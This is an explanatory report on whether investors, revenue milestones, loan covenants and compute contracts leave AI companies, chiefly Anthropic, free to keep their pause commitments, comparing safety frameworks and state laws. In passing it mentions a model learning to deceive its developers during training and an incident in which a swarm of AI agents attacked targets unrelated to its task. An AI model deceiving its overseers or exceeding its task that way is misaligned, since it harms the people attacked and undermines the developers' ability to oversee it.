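# Whether an AI company's investors and revenue targets leave it free to pause

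## Pause promises and the money behind AI companies

A pause commitment is an AI company's promise to stop or delay training or releasing a model under conditions it names beforehand. A model is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. A company trains one by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips for weeks or months, then releases (or deploys) it by selling access. Since 2023, several leading developers have made such promises. They have also raised enormous sums and signed long contracts for computing power in that time, on the expectation that new models would keep arriving and selling. Whether a company could keep its promise therefore depends partly on what its investors, lenders and suppliers can do while it has nothing new to sell.

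### The promise

Companies usually put the promise in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will test models for dangerous abilities, what safeguards they will add, and what they will do if the safeguards fall short. These abilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks and automating AI research. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks. In extreme cases, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the testing organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework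 by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

If a company waits until a dangerous model turns up to decide whether to pause, it will already have paid for the training, customers will expect the product, and a rival may be weeks from launching its own. It is easier to write an honest rule before anyone knows which model it will affect. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the usual form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if it needs time to build them. This appeals to businesses because they don't have to slow down unless a model reaches that capability and the safeguards aren't ready.

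Anthropic (2026) says in its policy's change log that it wanted to give other developers an example to draw on. The log lists eight versions in under three years, which shows that a company can rewrite a rule it wrote itself. California's Senate Bill 53 gives pause promises some legal weight by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developer still chooses most of the content.

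In November 2026 Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. It told investors that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of AI progress that AI itself has dramatically accelerated (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting that definition would trigger extra safety rules. In the same amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing.

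### Delay, stop, withdraw

A "pause" can mean delaying the release of a finished model, stopping a training run temporarily or permanently, or withdrawing a model that customers already use.

Each addresses a different danger. Delaying release keeps a dangerous ability from members of the public who might misuse it. Stopping training addresses dangers that exist before customers use the model. Thieves may steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or it may learn to deceive its developers, who may be able to detect this only during training. Withdrawal addresses dangers that a company discovers after release.

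A company can promise one kind of pause without promising the others. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces Amazon's promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards, but no similar promise from Amazon about training. The Emirati developer G42 promises to restrict release if its release safeguards are inadequate, and to pause development if its security is inadequate. Anthropic also promised withdrawal, with a weaker model as the substitute, in a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

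The acts also differ in cost. A company that delays a release keeps earning from its older models. If it stops training, it keeps that income but pays for chips it may not be using and pushes back every later release. Only withdrawing a model cuts off existing income.

### Where the money comes from

The simplest way to raise money is to sell shares. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* (2026). Shareholders generally cannot demand their money back. They can sell their shares, decline to buy more, or vote if their shares carry votes.

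A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares, often at the next funding round. If the company's value rises before then, the noteholders' claim grows too, and accounting rules can require the company to book that growth as a loss even though it pays out no cash. Garfinkle (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that this is how Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Rijo reports an operating loss of $693 million for the same period, which is the better guide to whether the company could survive a pause.

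An ordinary loan is stricter because the lender expects interest and repayment on fixed dates, however much the borrower sells, and usually sets conditions on how the borrower runs its finances.

AI companies also take money from their own suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, rent it computing power and resell its models to their cloud customers. During a pause, such a partner would still collect rent, but its shares in the AI company might lose value and it would earn less from reselling the models. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Any leverage those shareholders have over a pause probably comes from their contracts.

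The last source of money is a public listing, in which a company sells shares to anyone through a stock exchange. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, Parekh (2026) puts OpenAI's listing in 2027.

### The vocabulary of the contracts

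The examples in this table come from an invented company, Larkfield. It sells one model, takes in $10 million a month and spends $12 million.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tranche | One instalment of an investment, which the investor often pays only after the company meets a condition | An investor has paid Larkfield $100 million and has agreed to pay a second $100 million later. |
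| Revenue milestone | A sales or other commercial target whose achievement releases money or rights | The second $100 million arrives if Larkfield's run-rate revenue reaches $180 million within two years. |
| Covenant | A promise in a loan or investment contract whose breach gives the other side stated powers | Larkfield must keep at least $20 million in cash, or its bank may demand immediate repayment of a $30 million loan. |
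| Waiver | The other side's agreement not to enforce a missed milestone or broken covenant | Larkfield's cash drops to $18 million and the bank agrees, for a fee, to take no action for three months. |
| Take-or-pay contract | A purchase contract under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it bought | Larkfield owes a data-centre operator $7 million a month even if the chips sit idle. |
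| Run-rate revenue | Recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year | Larkfield took in $10 million in May, so its run-rate revenue is $120 million. |
| Runway | How long a company's cash lasts at a given rate of loss | With $48 million in cash and a loss of $2 million a month, Larkfield has 24 months. |

Run-rate revenue needs the most care because companies quote it constantly and count it differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both multiply four weeks of revenue by thirteen, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions times twelve, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. They also differ on sales through cloud partners. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only the share it keeps on certain partner sales. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue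 chasm, explained* (2026), a person familiar with Anthropic's finances puts the difference at 6 to 10% of Anthropic's revenue. A difference of that size can determine whether a company has met a revenue milestone, so a contract that sets one needs to state the formula.

Run-rate revenue also exaggerates the effect of a short pause. If Larkfield withdrew its model for one month, it would lose about 8% of its yearly revenue, but its run-rate revenue for that month would be zero.

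### Contract, cash and expectation

Contracts can put financial pressure on a company not to pause. If the company misses a target because it held back a model, an investor may withhold a tranche of funding, or a partner may gain or withhold some right. This kind of pressure is the easiest to find, because it is written down, and the easiest to remove, because the parties can add an exception for pauses. A waiver also removes it, but gives the other party a say in how long the pause can last.

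A pause can strain a company's cash even if it has missed no revenue target, because bills still fall due while income slows or stops. Take-or-pay contracts make this worse because the largest bill does not shrink when the company uses less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Sebastian Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of it payable regardless of use, while many of its customers could cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet those commitments.

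That warning is about later years, and Anthropic is not short of money now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that, even before the listing, the company had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

The share price, the terms of the next funding round and the value of staff pay all depend on expected growth, which a pause would put in doubt. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) of 40 to 50%. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the company's run-rate revenue was $81 billion in November 2026. Revenue would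 have to grow more than fourfold in about four years to reach the bottom of PitchBook's range. PitchBook estimates that the company's fair value would drop by 70 to 81% if its gross margin fell below 35%.

Nobody can enforce an expectation, but it still affects the people who decide whether to pause. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on the first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). If the company announced a pause, the share price would show investors' reaction within minutes. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so the value of the other 90% depended on the later share price.

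Investors might still prefer a pause to a disaster, particularly at a company that sells itself on safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. It also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow the company's releases.

### How the pressures come apart

Suppose Larkfield finishes a new model, finds that it gives real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, and delays the release by six months. The old model still brings in $10 million a month. Larkfield loses $12 million over those six months, which leaves $36 million in the bank, well above the $20 million its covenant requires. It has paid every bill and broken no contract, and it still has eighteen months to reach the revenue milestone.

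Before the delay, though, investors valued Larkfield at $2.4 billion, twenty times its run-rate revenue, because sales had been doubling every year. Sales are now flat, and new investors will pay only ten times revenue, which values the company at $1.2 billion. To raise the same sum as before, Larkfield has to sell twice as many shares, and employees who received stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) at the old valuation would lose money by exercising them. Nothing in Larkfield's contracts prevented the delay, but its board might refuse one because of these financial losses.

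If the milestone's deadline had fallen in the fifth month of the delay, Larkfield would have lost the second $100 million while it still had enough cash for more than a year and a half. The contract would have put pressure on the company even though it wasn't short of cash, and extending the deadline would have removed that pressure.

If the old model were the dangerous one and Larkfield took it off sale with nothing to replace it, the company's income would stop. It would still owe $7 million a month for computing and $5 million a month for salaries and everything else, so its runway would shrink from 24 months to four. Early in the third month, its cash would fall below the covenant's floor, and the bank could demand $30 million when Larkfield had less than $20 million. Extending the milestone would not help. Larkfield would need a waiver from the bank, relief from the data-centre operator,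 or a reserve set aside beforehand.

### What to ask about a company

So the answer depends on which pause the company might need and which pressure it would meet. Someone judging a real company, or drafting its financing, can take the questions in this order:

1. What has the company promised: to delay, to stop, to withdraw, or only to consider doing so?
2. Which tranches or rights can investors withhold if it misses its targets?
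3. What would each kind of pause cost, and for how long could the company pay?
4. Who can order a pause, and who can overrule that person?
5. What have AI companies done when safety and revenue conflicted?
6. How do drug companies and their partners divide the cost when a safety problem delays a product?
7. How do energy companies decide on a safety shutdown when they have debts to service and output targets to meet?
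8. Which financing terms would leave an AI company room to pause, and what would investors want in return?

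## What the company has actually promised

A pause commitment can sound strict but leave a company free to carry on. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, publishes this promise: "We will not release a model that gives significant help to people making biological weapons until our safeguards are adequate, unless a competitor has already released a similar model."

Larkfield's own staff would run the tests for "significant help", so the company controls whether the promise takes effect. Even then, the promise requires Larkfield to stop only the release, so it can keep training. Larkfield hasn't named anyone to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, which probably leaves that decision to its chief executive. Its board can delete the promise as late as the day before a launch. Once a rival releases a similar model, Larkfield can release its own without any safeguards.

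Readers can assess any real commitment by asking what triggers it, what must then stop, who decides, who can amend it and what excuses the company. The terms on amendments and excuses deserve the closest reading when the concern is money, because a company under financial pressure will probably try to use them before it openly breaks its word.

### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set stricter safeguards for more capable models, in tiers called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its models advanced faster than it could put the safeguards in place. The promise covered training as well as release and did not depend on what other companies did.

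The policy had a narrow exception about competitors. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

The main promise survived for more than two years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. The details underneath kept moving, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records:

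- In October 2024 Anthropic doubled the amount of accumulated improvement it allowed between full assessments, from three months' worth to six. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. Reaching that point would now prompt more tests.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.
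- In May 2025 it decided that its third safety level, ASL-3, need not protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It said the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It defended the change on insiders by arguing that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a trick that unlocks the model than through theft. These may well be good reasons, but the changes still show that a company can keep the exact wording of its main promise while changing what it has to do to meet it.

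The exception about competitors also became broader. It had previously required a rogue state or an imminent catastrophe. A footnote in the second generation of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

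### What version 3 removed

Anthropic rewrote the whole document on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and the strict safety standard is now among the recommendations. The company wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others trained and released models without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

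In the announcement, Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Its tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The US government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. And one company might not be able to build some of the protection the old policy required. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would defeat the policy's purpose. Critics dispute this account of its motives.

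Some promises in version 3 hold whatever competitors do. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, which could delay a release if a new model didn't work with them. It has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out how dangerous its models are and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned improvements, though its goals "are not hard commitments".

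If Anthropic finds that a model falls short of the standard it recommends to the industry, in most cases it no longer has to stop, but it must disclose the shortfall in a Risk Report and explain why it is going ahead.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors, and they apply only to "highly capable" models. That term has a narrow meaning. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies in either of two ways:

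1. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times their cost.
2. AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double speed, a year's gain would be 81-fold.

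Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it specified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic argues that AI might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes, in which case there would be no runaway acceleration to guard against. The change also makes the promise harder to trigger.

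A model that helped a novice build a biological weapon, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of progress, would not trigger any promise in the appendix. In the previous section, Larkfield delayed that kind of model for six months.

For models that do qualify, the appendix sets out three situations:

- Anthropic has built such a model or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
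- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- One competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

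The promise leaves out the case in which a close rival has weak safeguards, when a pause would be hardest commercially. That may also be the usual case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead. If either is right, a delay that lasts only as long as the lead would be short, and the promise might never apply.

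In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix leaves out. This statement makes clear that the company may pause, but doesn't oblige it to.

The appendix may soon matter in practice. Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatic acceleration, which is one of the two ways a model can become "highly capable". The promise to delay already applies when such a model is imminent. The *Financial Times* later reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. Whether Anthropic has to delay would then depend mostly on how it judges its rivals.

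The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on development and release. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report. The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.

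The policy does not list lost revenue as an excuse. It mentions the company's commercial agreements once, when it assigns the Responsible Scaling Officer to "reviewing major contracts", such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. An officer who took this job seriously could object to a revenue milestone that penalized the company for a safety delay, but the duty to review a contract does not by itself give the officer the power to veto it.

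### How other companies' promises compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) differ most in what they require the company to stop and what exceptions they allow. The dates matter because these companies can also replace their frameworks whenever they like.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
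|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | A model reaches a "critical capability level" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack |
| What must stop | Release at High, and further development at Critical, until safeguards are good enough | General release, until the company accepts a written argument that the model is safe | Release at High, and development at Critical |
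| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance bodies | Senior leaders |
| Who can amend | The company | The company | The company |
| What excuses it | A rival's release of a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, under conditions | Other developers' failure to adopt similar protections | No express exception for rivals |

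Under its exception for rivals, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released or developed such a system, and judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's exception is looser, because its adoption of the framework's protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It could therefore withhold them even if no rival had done anything dangerous. Meta has no such clause, but it could argue that its model doesn't "uniquely enable" an attack if a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible.

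OpenAI's requirements stand unless it can confirm that a rival has acted dangerously. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has good evidence that its rivals are either well behind or all careful. Companies keep their best models and their safety work partly secret, so such evidence will often be missing. In that case, OpenAI would still have to meet its requirements, but Anthropic's promise would not require it to delay.

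Under all of these clauses, a rival's launch may give a company an excuse to stop waiting just when the launch threatens its sales and gives its investors reason to want a quick response.

### What Amodei's essays add

Anthropic's chief executive has made other promises outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

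Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its safety commitments. The other two steps depend on other companies and on governments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which would need government support to be legal. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

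In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also announced two restraints that Anthropic would accept without waiting for anyone else.

One of Anthropic's promises is to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if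 the work isn't good enough by January, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security.

Lotz also lists paused launches among Anthropic's voluntary steps, and Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models. The six weeks, however, apply to training.

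The other restraint is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research into making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on everyone. As described, the rule restricts only Anthropic's own research, so the company could still sell the model during those two weeks. The rule therefore costs little revenue, which makes it easier to keep when money is tight.

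Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might develop, tried to work out how much time these steps would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
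| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects his model slightly understates the effect. Most of the work that leads to more capable models is research, which continues during the delay.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. He and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay could lose Anthropic a good part of its lead over a competitor and still hardly change the date at which AI becomes dangerous. The lost lead is the relevant measure for judging whether the company will bear a commercial cost, while the change in date is better for judging how much safety the delay adds.

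Even the commercial cost is hard to check from outside. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and now be using its chips for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. The embedded evaluators may be able to answer that.

More fundamentally, Lifland objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14 days more harshly. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, so waits of 14 days each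 would total 12 weeks.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes the strategy behind the promises. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic succeeds commercially with responsible practices and competitors copy them. Mowshowitz replies that competitors also copy the race to build superintelligence, and that Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a company could keep every promise in both essays and still make the world more dangerous. His objection affects how much an investor or regulator should give up to help Anthropic keep its promises, though not whether Anthropic can afford to keep them.

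When Anthropic updated its policy page two days after the second essay, the page still listed version 3.4, from July, as the current text. The 14-day wait is therefore backed only by the chief executive's word. More commitments may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap schedules a policy framework on the pace of development, though Anthropic doesn't treat its roadmap goals as binding.

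### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more, as Lawfare notes. Since January 2026, California has required these developers to follow their published frameworks and has forbidden them to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do.

A company may lawfully weaken its framework, but California requires it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. It can't lawfully leave a promise in the framework and quietly ignore it. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in February 2026, when the law was already in force.

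Even that protection may not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and says it handles legal requirements in separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise in the policy's appendix would clearly violate California law only if Anthropic had also made that promise in the framework, which it publishes to comply with the law. Comparing the two documents would show whether it had.

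New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state's law requires a company to stop training because a rival, an investor or the public thinks a model is too dangerous.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have agreed under the accord to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors could make a broken promise easier to detect, but the accord doesn't make a company's commitment to pause legally binding.

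The fines are tiny compared with the sums at stake. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its November run-rate of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. Its computing commitments total $895.4 billion. If a pause threatened a large contract, the fine alone would not change the decision. Damage to the company's reputation might, as might lawsuits from shareholders, who can now argue that a false safety promise misled them.

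Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices are "no longer sufficient". Amodei's second essay goes further and proposes letting the government block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that, though he expects the judgments to be contested. If the government had this power, a company it blocked could tell its investors that it had no choice.

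### Anthropic's promises by strength

| Promise | What stands behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the framework it publishes under Californian law | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Anthropic writes the framework and can change it |
| Keep current protections against chemical and biological misuse, and publish Risk Reports | The policy, whatever rivals do | The board can amend the policy without notice |
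| Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all close rivals are careful | The policy, under conditions | No promise if a close rival is careless |
| Delay the next pretraining run by at least six weeks | A public announcement with dates | It covers one model, and research continues |
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | A public announcement | Anthropic calls it an experiment |
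| "Strongly consider" a pause in other cases, and stop if AI can't be built safely | Anthropic's own judgment | No test shows when it applies |
| Slow down along with the rest of the industry | Nothing until companies and governments agree | Anthropic can't bring it about alone |

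## What investors can withhold if targets are missed

Investors have promised AI companies tens of billions of dollars that they will pay only if certain conditions are met. Whether a pause would delay that money depends on the conditions. A company can easily miss a sales target while its model is off the market, but it might still meet a target for installed chips.

Four facts matter about each deal: what event releases the money, whether a pause would prevent that event, how much the company would lose, and whether the contract has a safety exception. A safety exception is a clause that excuses or postpones an obligation if a safety decision delays it. None of the deals below has a publicly known safety exception, but the companies have blacked out enough text that one could exist.

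### Google's revenue targets for Anthropic

In April 2026 Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately, at a valuation of $350 billion, and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Neither company would explain the targets to ITPro (*Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*). Anthropic published the contracts in October, when it filed to list its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the targets are for revenue, but Anthropic blacked out the amounts.

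A pause is more likely to make a company miss a revenue target than any other common condition set by investors, especially if the company withdraws a model. Delaying a release or stopping a training run would make it miss the target only if it needed the new model to reach the target in time.

Anthropic may have already passed some of the targets. Its run-rate revenue had just crossed $30 billion in April, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, and reached $81 billion in November. Unless Google set the targets very high, a pause now might come too late to make Anthropic miss them. A pause could still matter if the contract requires revenue to be above the target on the day Google pays.

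Google has also paid some of the money early. Anthropic's May funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The other $10 billion probably came from Google, because its conditional commitment had fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion by the time Anthropic listed. In November, Google bought about $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, which counted towards its commitment. Anthropic got that cash without having to meet the conditions, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Another $10 billion remains conditional.

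Google therefore gave up its power to withhold at least a third of the $30 billion, simply by paying early.

### Amazon's capacity milestones for Anthropic

Amazon announced a similar deal four days before Google's. It would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones". Rijo reports that the contract measures these milestones in units of computing capacity rather than sales, and that Anthropic blacked out the number of units. In the same deal, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, so the investment seems designed to grow with Amazon's cloud business.

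Anthropic could delay a release, and perhaps even withdraw a model, without missing a capacity milestone as long as it kept taking the chips. It would be more likely to miss one if it stopped a large training run and asked Amazon to postpone the next batch of chips. That would depend on whether the milestone measures capacity ordered, delivered or in use. If it is based on orders or deliveries, Anthropic has a reason to keep accepting chips during a pause even if it has no safe use for them.

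By the end of June, Amazon had paid another $5 billion and had $15 billion left to invest, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon did not take part in the private sale in November, so it can probably still withhold that $15 billion.

Amazon would have a good reason to waive a missed milestone. If withholding the money damaged Anthropic, Amazon could lose far more on its existing stake in the company than it saved. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued that stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, about sixteen times the unpaid amount. But Amazon might think the pause was hurting its stake, and threaten to withhold the money unless Anthropic ended the pause.

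Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so neither can vote against a pause. Their contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%.

### What the listing changed

AMD, which makes AI chips, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in stages, as Anthropic received AMD's chips and put them to use. AMD paid $2.5 billion at the listing, which Zinner says covers the first half of the commitment. If a pause slowed the installation of AMD's chips, Anthropic would lose none of this investment until it had passed the halfway point.

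According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft promised Anthropic "up to" $5 billion and Nvidia "up to" $10 billion in November 2025, and they paid part of this in February 2026. The phrase "up to" doesn't make clear whether the rest was conditional. Both companies bought more shares at the listing.

In April, Google and Amazon together offered Anthropic $50 billion in conditional funding, compared with the $30 billion it had raised in its entire February round. Losing that money would have been a serious setback. But in November, the company received $91.6 billion from its public offering, including extra shares bought by the banks that ran it, and another $26 billion from seven suppliers in a private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). It expected to keep about $117 billion of the total after fees.

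Google, Amazon and AMD could still withhold about $27.5 billion between them, less than a quarter of what Anthropic had just raised. The possibility of losing an investor's next instalment is therefore currently a weak reason for Anthropic not to pause. Such a loss would have been much more serious for a smaller company, or for Anthropic a year earlier.

### Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI

On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It was to pay $15 billion on 31 March and the other $35 billion later. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and the contract itself, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), give three ways for the later money to arrive:

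- Amazon can choose to buy some or all of the shares at any time before OpenAI goes public.
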